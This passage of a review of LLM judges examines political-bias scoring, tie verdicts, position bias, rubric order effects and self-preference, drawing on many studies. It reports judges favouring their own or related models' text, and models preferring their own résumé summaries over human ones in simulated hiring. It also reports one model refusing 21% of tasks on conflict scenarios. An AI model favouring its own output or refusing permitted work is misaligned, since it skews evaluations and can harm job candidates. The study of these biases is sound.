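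The formula could explain most of that offset. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, with a weight of −1. Each trait is scored from 0 to 20, and the formula subtracts 10 before applying the weight. Suppose a balanced answer scores 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 4 for moral certainty and 10 for every other trait. Its total is then 8 × 0.875 + (−6) × (−1) = +13, even though the answer doesn't favor any left-wing policy. The judges may also have a lean of their own, but we can't separate the two causes from a single balanced answer.

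In the main result, seven of the eight tested models had average scores between about +25 and +39, which Khetan and Khetan describe as left-leaning. But if +15.5 represents balance on this scale, the offset accounts for more than half of the lowest of those scores.

High agreement gave no warning of this, and it couldn't have. Write the score that judge j gives an answer as

sⱼ = t + c + bⱼ + eⱼ

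where t is the right score, c is a lean that all the judges share, bⱼ is the judge's own lean and eⱼ is noise. The difference between two judges is

s₁ − s₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The shared lean c has dropped out, so two judges will be equally far apart whether c is 0 or 15. Averaging any number of judges leaves c in the result. Choosing judges from different developers helps with bⱼ, but c can come from anything the judges share, such as similar training data or the rubric. Finding c requires an answer whose correct score is known, or an experiment that changes only the suspected cause.

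*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models pairs of hypothetical war crimes and other violations of international law, identical except that the two countries swapped roles. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two responses to each pair, scored how unequally they treated the countries on a scale from 0 to 15, and named the country they favored. To test whether the judge's own view of the countries affected its verdicts, the researchers had it judge 1,050 pairs again with names, capitals, leaders and other clues hidden.

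Hiding the countries' names barely changed the scores for unequal treatment, which fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional countries, where there was no real identity to hide. The verdicts on who was favored changed much more. Among the pairs involving Israel in which the judge saw a favorite, the favorite was Israel in 78% with names visible and 50% with names hidden. The figure for the United States fell from 79% to 54%, and for Ukraine only from 82% to 72%. The share moved closer to 50% for 11 of 24 countries.

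Abboud and colleagues don't conclude that the judge was prejudiced. A judge may need to know the countries to recognize loaded language, since whether "disputed territory" is neutral depends on the territory. Their test can't distinguish that knowledge from a prior opinion, and it used few pairs per country. It does suggest that the judge is safer to use for measuring how unequal two responses are than for deciding whom they favor.

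Two annotators scored 50 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. When they and the judge both named a favored country, they named the same one 96% of the time. This agreement doesn't rule out bias in the judge, because the annotators, like the judge, saw the real country names. If they shared the judge's biases about those countries, they would have agreed with it anyway.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade political bias

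Both companies use LLM judges, which they call graders, to measure the political bias of their own chatbots. OpenAI's goal, stated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), is for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. Its test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI publishes new metrics to gauge political bias in AI* (2025). The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political tone, expressing its own political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing political requests. It scores each response from 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly biased), and OpenAI calibrated it with reference responses, according to *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*.

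Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares responses to pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay on why a higher minimum wage helps workers, and the other for one on why it hurts them. *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude's political even-handedness* describes a test of 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused.

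A paired test relies less on a definition of neutrality. OpenAI's grader needs a standard for what an unbiased answer about the minimum wage looks like, while Anthropic's only has to detect that one essay is thorough and the other grudging. But the two requests in a pair may not deserve equal treatment. If the evidence strongly favors one side, an honest essay for the other side needs more caveats, and the grader has to judge whether those caveats reflect accuracy or bias.

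Anthropic's grader produces a probability for each verdict, and *political-neutrality-eval*, Anthropic's published code for the test, turns it into a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A pair rated 51% likely to be even-handed therefore counts the same as one rated 99%, and the published percentages of even-handed pairs don't show how many were close calls.

To check the grader, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts. News coverage described the agreement as high. That suggests the grades aren't very noisy but, for the reason given above, doesn't show whether the three models share a lean. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. When staff read the responses, they found that the graders had applied "even-handed" differently. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed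 although one response, while polite and neutral, hadn't done what the user asked.

### Who decides which viewpoints are legitimate?

That misunderstanding is a small example of what Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the debate through which people would normally work out or contest the meaning. Their main example of an LLM judge is OpenAI's bias grader, whose rubric relies on terms that political traditions disagree about, such as "objectivity", "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Someone who considers a position illegitimate will see no bias in leaving it out. The grader has to adopt some meaning of "legitimate" before it can score anything, and the score then makes that choice look like a measurement.

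More detailed definitions solve only part of the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries. A rubric can specify that a viewpoint is legitimate if a substantial share of experts or voters holds it, but "substantial" leaves unclear whether a view held by 8% of voters and a handful of economists qualifies.

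Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss research by He and colleagues in which several models applied principles from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its models. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as benefiting humanity. He and colleagues treat such disagreement as a fault to remove by rewriting the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the unusual view that it shows reasonable people could apply the principle differently, and that unanimous judges would be more worrying because they would hide this. That seems right for values, but much less so for facts, where judges may disagree simply because some are wrong.

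Human raters also apply their own ideas of legitimacy, which they usually don't write down. A written rubric can at least be inspected. For example, Khetan and Khetan published the weights used in PoliticsBench, so any reader can see that the formula counts nuance as left-wing, change the weights and recalculate the scores. Critics could test a definition of "legitimate viewpoint" in the same way, by running the grader with two rival definitions and comparing the results.

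However, the rubric shows only what the grader was told, not how it interpreted the words. Feuer and colleagues also found that judges' verdicts often don't follow from their own rubric scores. Both graders had instructions for the same task, so Anthropic discovered the two readings of "even-handed" by reading responses. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company also acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

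*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual paper, so it doesn't measure how often the problem does harm. It also accepts that models must often choose one meaning to be useful. A reasonable minimum for a bias score is to publish the definition behind it and show how much the score changes under a definition that critics prefer. If a model looks neutral under both definitions, the dispute over them hardly matters for that model.

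### When is a tie the right verdict?

A judge that declared a tie every time would get a perfect neutrality score on the No-Consensus Benchmark, because every question in it is supposed to be contested. It would also declare a tie between an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism and one denying it. So a fair test of neutrality must also include questions with clear answers, on which a tie counts as an error.

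A model can also score well on even-handedness by refusing to answer. In *Poli-Bias*, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for unequal treatment, but it refused the task in 21% of its responses on countries in conflict or tension. It usually refused both versions of a scenario, so the refusals rarely counted as unequal treatment. Abboud and colleagues attribute part of its low score to consistent refusal.

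Whether a tie is right depends on what the user asked. If the user asks which of two essays on the minimum wage is better argued, a judge can pick a winner without taking a position on the minimum wage, and a tie is right only if the essays are about equally good. If the user asks which essay reaches the correct conclusion about employment, the judge should decide based on the evidence. If there is too little evidence to decide, "unknown" is a better answer than a tie, because a tie can suggest that both conclusions are equally well supported.

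When a dispute is over a criterion, declaring a tie often evades the question, because someone may already have settled the criterion. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. People disagree about it worldwide, but a judge asked about a particular country should apply that country's law.

A tie is easiest to defend in disputes over values and taste, when the user hasn't said whose values to apply. If the reference label is the full distribution of human answers, a tie can be read as a 50/50 prediction. When people split 70 to 30, the tie's squared-difference penalty is 0.08, compared with 0.18 for a verdict entirely for the majority. The tie does better until the majority reaches 75%. The benchmark's usual limit is 70%, so on questions within that limit a tie describes public opinion better than any one-sided verdict, though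 reporting the actual split would be better still.

In some uses, a tie is effectively a verdict for one side. If two parties to a contract ask a judge who should be paid, a tie leaves the money with whoever already holds it. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what happens if the judge declares a tie.

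## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In a pairwise comparison of an essay that predicts job losses and one that denies them, for example, the judge might prefer whichever essay comes first.

### A model of position bias

A judge that isn't perfectly predictable has some probability of choosing answer A over answer B. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the probability of choosing B. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance for each answer, and positive values favor A. A simple model of position bias is:

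log-odds of choosing A = q + b, when A comes first

log-odds of choosing A = q − b, when A comes second

Here q is how much better the judge finds A than B, and b is the advantage of coming first. A judge that favors the second answer has a negative b. With b = 0.5, the chance of choosing A is:

| Pair | q | No position bias | A comes first | A comes second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 55% | 67% | 43% |
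| Clear | 2 | 88% | 92% | 82% |

For the close pair, b is larger than q, so swapping the answers changes which one is more likely to win. For the clear pair, A is more likely to win in either position.

Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the bias, since ((q + b) + (q − b)) / 2 = q. For the close pair, the log-odds of 0.7 and −0.3 average to 0.2. But this doesn't make a close pair easier to decide. If q is 0.05, the corrected chance of choosing A is 51%, so the judge barely favors A even without the bias.

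In the model, q is the difference the judge perceives. So two essays on the minimum wage may differ greatly in accuracy and still be a close pair for a judge that can't tell which one describes the evidence correctly.

### How biased are current judges?

Judges differ widely in the size of b. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, gave three judges pairs of summaries of the same news article, in both orders and at temperature zero. Each judge had to reply with a single letter, for the first summary, the second or a tie. The table shows how often the verdict depended on the order, apparently out of 1,000 comparisons:

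| Judge | Verdict depended on order | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Estimated b | Chance of choosing the first of two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 | 1% |

In the remaining cases, the judge presumably declared a tie in one order only. The last column leaves ties out. The estimates of b come from the researchers' statistical model, which also uses human ratings. (Their formula for the log-odds is 2θ ± 2β, so b is twice their β.)

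The counts alone give a rough check. The odds of choosing A when A comes first are e^(q+b), and the odds of choosing B when B comes first are e^(b−q). Multiplying the two cancels q and leaves e^(2b), which is also the ratio of double wins for first place to double wins for second place. So b is about half the natural logarithm of that ratio. For GPT-4o-mini this gives ½ ln(27/273) = −1.16, very close to the fitted value. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives −3.3, but first place had only one double win, which is too few to estimate the ratio well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a slight preference for the second summary. Zhang and colleagues call it effectively unbiased, but a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

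Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judges. On MT-Bench pairs shown in both orders, the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by between 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). If the two answers in every pair had been equally good, a difference of 0.192 would correspond to a b of about 0.8 or −0.8. The actual b must be further from zero, because position matters less when one answer is clearly better.

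Newer judges weren't always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, higher than the 0.045 of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 0.05, but two of them, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, did not. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable.

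The share of wins can also hide a bias. If a judge favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, the two effects cancel. GPT-4o-mini had a bias of only 0.047 by this measure, yet it changed 12.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places.

The two studies found very different biases in Claude Haiku 4.5. Its bias on MT-Bench was 0.041, a middling value, while on news summaries it almost always chose whichever came second. The tasks and the prompts both differed, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference. Requiring a single-letter reply may have contributed, since it left the model no room to compare the summaries in writing. Either way, b depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model, so a low value on someone else's test doesn't guarantee a low value on one's own.

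As the model predicts, verdicts on harder items usually depend more on the order of the answers. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for this, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 7.7% to 25.3%. But the share fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. A judge that can work out which answer is correct doesn't find the pair close, even if a weaker judge does.

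Reversing the order of the answers changes fewer verdicts than it did in the first studies, for which Norman and colleagues cite rates of 25% to 50%, but small models are still in that range. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that reversal changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, a much larger model.

### Why repeating a comparison doesn't reveal the bias

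A user who doubts a verdict and asks again with the answers in the same order reduces only the noise, because every repetition includes the position bias b. Norman and colleagues call the combination of high repeatability and strong bias a consistency–bias paradox. Besides Qwen 3 8B, their example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a test–retest reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

Claude Haiku 4.5 may be a more extreme case. In Ayyagari's tests on a set of chatbot prompts, it changed only 0.13% of its verdicts over ten identical runs, far fewer than the other three judges. Checking only its repeatability would not have revealed how it behaved on the news summaries.

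Ayyagari suggests that the noise that remains at temperature zero comes from the servers that run the model. They process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how numbers are rounded or which parts of the model handle a request. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that the noise can affect some judges' rankings. Two versions of Claude Sonnet, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their top three or top five models in roughly half of the comparisons between identical runs.

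Ayyagari also measured noise separately for each order of the answers. In one pilot test, 2.86% of repeated verdicts changed in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. However, one of the two models was much stronger, so most pairs were probably easy to judge.

In Yagubyan's study, where the order varied between runs, a few questions accounted for most of the 13.6% of verdicts that went against the judge's usual one. The median question had only 4% of runs against the usual verdict for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but eight questions exceeded 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. (With ties allowed, the most common verdict can have less than half of the runs.)

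Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to technical variation of the kind described above. But GPT-4.1-mini still split its verdicts 50/50 on one question. A perfectly repeatable judge would produce the same split if it always chose the answer in the same position and the answers kept swapping places.

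The same study reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. This may not be position bias, because the study uses "A" sometimes for the answer shown first and sometimes for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. Yagubyan acknowledges that the model's preference for its own answers could partly explain the result.

### Order effects inside a rubric

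Order may also matter in pointwise judging, where the judge sees only one answer. A rubric often lists the possible scores with a description of each, say from 1 for an essay that ignores the evidence on the minimum wage to 5 for one that weighs it carefully. The judge has to choose from this list, as in a multiple-choice test, and may favor scores listed near the top or the bottom.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the scores in a rubric affects which one a judge chooses, using six open-weight models. They presented each five-point rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every place. A judge that ignores position would choose each place 20% of the time, regardless of which scores it gives. When scoring news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B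 had the opposite bias, choosing the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral, at 20.3% and 21.1%.

If the rubric lists the scores from 1 to 5, a judge that favors the first option should score too low, and one that favors the last should score too high. If every score shifted by the same amount, the top answer would stay the same, but position bias affects borderline answers more than clear ones. Changing only the order of the scores in the rubric altered which of four candidate answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. The top candidates may often have been about equally good, so many of these changes may have done little harm. They matter more when a developer trains a model on the highest-scoring answer.

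Using fewer options doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues tried scales with two, three, five and nine points, and for five of the six judges the bias was weakest at three or five.

Order also matters when one prompt asks for several scores. Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of criteria such as coherence and relevance shifted the scores, even though the prompt no longer listed the score options. A user can avoid this by scoring each criterion in a separate call, but four criteria then require four calls instead of one.

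### Do the verdicts fit a single ranking?

Verdicts on different pairs can also contradict each other. A judge comparing three essays on the minimum wage might prefer the first to the second because it is more detailed, the second to the third because it is clearer, and the third to the first because it is more cautious. No ranking fits all three verdicts. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive.

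Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges for two kinds of inconsistency without human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, and each judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the two orders gave conflicting verdicts. The second is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

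In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much closer in quality.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy | Conflicting pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
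| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 3.4 | 8.9 |

The two measures overlap because every conflicting pair requires at least one change. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs per question, or 3.75 pairs, which accounts for all but about 0.3 of the 4.1 changes. So these results mostly show that verdicts conflict between the two orders, and show little further contradiction between pairs. Some further contradictions may go undetected, because a pair with conflicting verdicts needs only one change to fit a ranking, whichever answer the ranking places higher.

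Position bias doesn't explain all of the conflict either. Each judge ran at its default temperature and judged each order once, so noise also contributed. In the model above, a judge that has no position bias and chooses A with 55% probability would give conflicting verdicts about half the time.

Feng and colleagues gave the same task to 20 graduate students, using a sample of 50 questions. A different student judged each order, so that no one would remember an earlier choice. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted less often, but the students' rates include ordinary disagreement between people, whereas the same model judged both orders.

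The researchers suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed to fit the verdicts into one ranking fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge with conflicting verdicts on 40% of pairs would still have them on about 34%. If shifting criteria were the main cause, a fixed rubric should have improved the ranking measure most, but that measure improved less. Writing a rubric first takes little extra work and seems to help, though on a contested question the rubric may itself favor one side.

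Feng and colleagues also found that more consistent judges made fewer errors on two tests with known answers, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. This may be because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. A judge could also score perfectly on both of the study's consistency tests by always preferring the longer answer.

### What the remedies cost and what they miss

The remedy that takes the least computation is to choose the order at random and ask once. Over thousands of comparisons, each chatbot comes first about half the time, so its win rate no longer depends much on position. But the order can still affect the verdict in a single case. For the close pair in the first table, essay A's chance of winning is 67% or 43%, depending on which order is drawn.

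Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes b from each pair. It doubles the number of calls, so ranking ten answers takes 90 comparisons instead of 45. It also requires the judge's probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't reveal. Without them, the user has to estimate the probabilities by running each order several times, which takes even more calls and works badly when the bias is strong. A judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries would choose the answer shown second nearly every time in both orders, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate q.

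The averaging also assumes that coming first helps both answers equally. Suppose it adds 0.5 for A but 0.9 for B, perhaps because a confident essay read first makes a cautious one look weak. The two log-odds are q + 0.5 and q − 0.9, and their average is q − 0.2, which would cancel A's advantage in the close pair.

A more common rule is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders, and to declare a tie otherwise. This rule needs no probabilities. If the judge chooses at random according to the model, with b = 0.5, the close pair ends in a tie 53% of the time, with A winning 28% and B winning 19%. The clear pair also ends in a tie 23% of the time, mostly because of noise. At temperature zero, a judge would usually give the more likely verdict, so the rule would produce a tie only if b was larger in size than q.

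If a rule treats every verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, such a tie means that the judge couldn't reliably separate the answers, not that it found them equally good. On the same pairs of summaries, this rule would produce 142 ties with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 with Claude Haiku 4.5, in addition to any that the judges declared themselves. In a contract dispute where a tie leaves the money with whoever already holds it, the choice of judge could decide the case. The parties can reduce this risk by measuring how often the judge's verdict changes with the order on similar cases before they agree to use it.

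Pairwise judges rarely declare a tie even when they can, so allowing ties does not replace swapping the order of the answers. Removing the option is worse, because Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices hide how often a judge considers two answers equal, much as they hide doubt in human raters. A user who wants to know which pairs are close should both allow ties and swap the order.

When a judge scores answers with a rubric, the counterpart of swapping the answers is to shuffle the score options and average the results. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders and ten runs with the same fixed order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Balanced orders agreed better with human scores than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for strongly biased judges, and never did detectably worse. Three orders gave about two-thirds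 of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%, so a user can use far fewer than ten. Some of the benefit probably comes from averaging varied judgments, which a fixed order doesn't provide because ten runs at temperature zero are nearly identical.

Swapping or shuffling the answers does not correct a bias that favors the same answer in every position. If a judge gives one essay an undeserved advantage of c because of its length or author, the log-odds become q + c + b in one order and q + c − b in the other. Their average is q + c, which still includes the full advantage.

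## Do judges favour their own writing?

LLM judges often assess text they wrote themselves. A developer may rank several chatbots using one of them as the judge, and someone in a dispute may draft a statement with the same model that later decides the case. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others, and it is one source of the advantage c in the model above.

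### Favoritism or better answers?

Suppose a model writes one of two essays on the minimum wage and then judges the pair. If it picks its own essay in 70% of such pairs, it may be biased, or it may write better essays. To tell which, we need to know how often its essay is actually better. When a question has a known answer, we can check which response is correct. Otherwise, independent judges can rate the same pairs, and we can estimate the model's bias by comparing how often they pick its essay with how often it does.

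*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on their own answers with a gold judgment, which combined the verdicts of three models that had written none of the answers. The gold judgment gave Qwen2.5-72B 54.5% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B. On the same pairs, Qwen gave itself 52.3% and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers, while Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because it gave itself more wins than Llama gave it.

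Human ratings can also provide a baseline for measuring self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The researchers take the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, which just gave a list, but GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings.

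However, an unbiased judge can also score high on this measure. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs. Suppose most people would prefer it in 97% of them, and each rater departs from the majority 10% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would match more than 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 22% of the votes against it, a difference of 0.78, because most votes against GPT-4 would come from raters departing from the majority. So the 0.52 doesn't establish that GPT-4 favoured itself.

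### Three proposed mechanisms

The main explanations for self-preference date from 2024 and early 2025. They are early results and may not hold for current judges.

One explanation is that judges recognize their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Versions that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly.

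Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend. But training on authorship also made the models more confident in their choices, which could strengthen both recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove causation. They also labeled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, and none for Llama 2.

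A judge may favour its own writing because the text is predictable to it, even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model, based on the probability the model assigns to each word. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues found that four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. They favoured it about as much when another model had written it, which suggests that they were responding to familiar text rather than to authorship. The researchers didn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

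The last explanation is shared training data. Developers often train one model, called the student, on text written by another. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour students trained on output from the judge itself, from another model in its family, or from a model that inherited training from the judge or passed training on to it. A judge and a writer can therefore be related even if different companies released them, and a user may have no way to find out unless the developers disclose their training data.

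### Separating self-preference from uncertainty

A judge that answered a question badly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. If it guesses between its own answer and a better one, it will choose its own half the time without favouring itself. A test that compares its verdicts with an answer key would count those choices as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to remove them. They start with questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model. They record the probability that the judge gives to its own answer, then replace that answer with one from a third model that also lost to the reference answer, and ask again:

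self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer over the reference) − P(judge picks the stand-in over the reference)

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to 20 mathematics problems an average probability of 54%. It gave the stand-ins, which were also wrong, 34%. Only the difference of 20 percentage points counts as self-preference.

The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons in total. One was *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The others were *Beyond the Surface*, the summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, and a study of reading comprehension. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant, and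 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

These are some of the individual results:

| Judge | Task | Items | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over stand-ins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 324 | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
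| Qwen2.5 32B | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 873 | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Some bias clearly remains, mostly in larger models. Small models such as Qwen2.5 0.5B seem to have been guessing. The original evidence for self-recognition came from news summaries, but here they gave the opposite result. GPT-4 was less likely to pick the worse summary when it had written it than when another model had. That test was small, however, and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse.

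The 89.6% is a share of all the probability that judges gave to their own worse answers, including the 50% that guessing produces, so it doesn't mean that 89.6% of every published bias estimate was an error. Chen and colleagues, for instance, take the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtract the win rate gold judges give them. Guessing adds nothing to that score if the answers deserve to win half the time.

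But their method has the same problem when a judge's answers are weak. If the gold judges gave a model only 8% of the wins, a model that guessed at random would give itself 50% and seem to overrate itself by 42 points. Chen and colleagues report 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B against Llama-3.1-70B, and only 2.1 points for the 14B version. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the stand-in test suggests the opposite, probably because it removes the effect of guessing.

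The stand-ins are imperfect matches because, although both answers lost to the reference, one may have lost by much more. Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter selections, one using only stand-ins with the same wrong answer and the other using only models of similar overall accuracy, and got consistent but less precise results. If a stand-in comes from the judge's own model family, the subtraction also removes any preference for that family, which would make the remaining bias look too small.

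### Preference for relatives and for machine-written text

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether judges favour text from models in their own family. The judges came from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). They assessed text from a smaller or larger model in the same family and from models in other families, but never text they had written themselves.

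The obvious measure is how much more a judge supports its own family than the other families. By that measure, Qwen favored itself by 16 points and Yi not at all. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the measure followed the quality of the answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). The researchers therefore kept the writer fixed and compared judges:

family preference = support from the related judge − average support from the unrelated judges

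All four families now showed a preference: 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't reduce the effect.

Guessing could still explain part of it. Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7% of the wins, compared with 42.1% from the other judges, but random guessing would also have given Yi about 50%. Gemma's result is stronger evidence because its judge gave Gemma 54.3%, compared with 45.9% from the others, and guessing can move a figure toward 50% but not past it. The study also supports the predictability explanation. Each word fragment was about twice as probable to a related judge as to an unrelated one, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

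Other studies have found small or inconsistent family effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same kind of comparison gave +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used the newer judges GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. On one measure of accuracy, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, but on the quality of descriptions, GPT-5.4 scored GPT lower than Gemini 3.1 did.

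The effect is much larger when the competing text was written by a human. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written before chatbots became common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82%. This is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, so 82% means that it chose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

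The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. The judge chose four candidates to interview from five human-written résumés and five versions with summaries it had written. The versions with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

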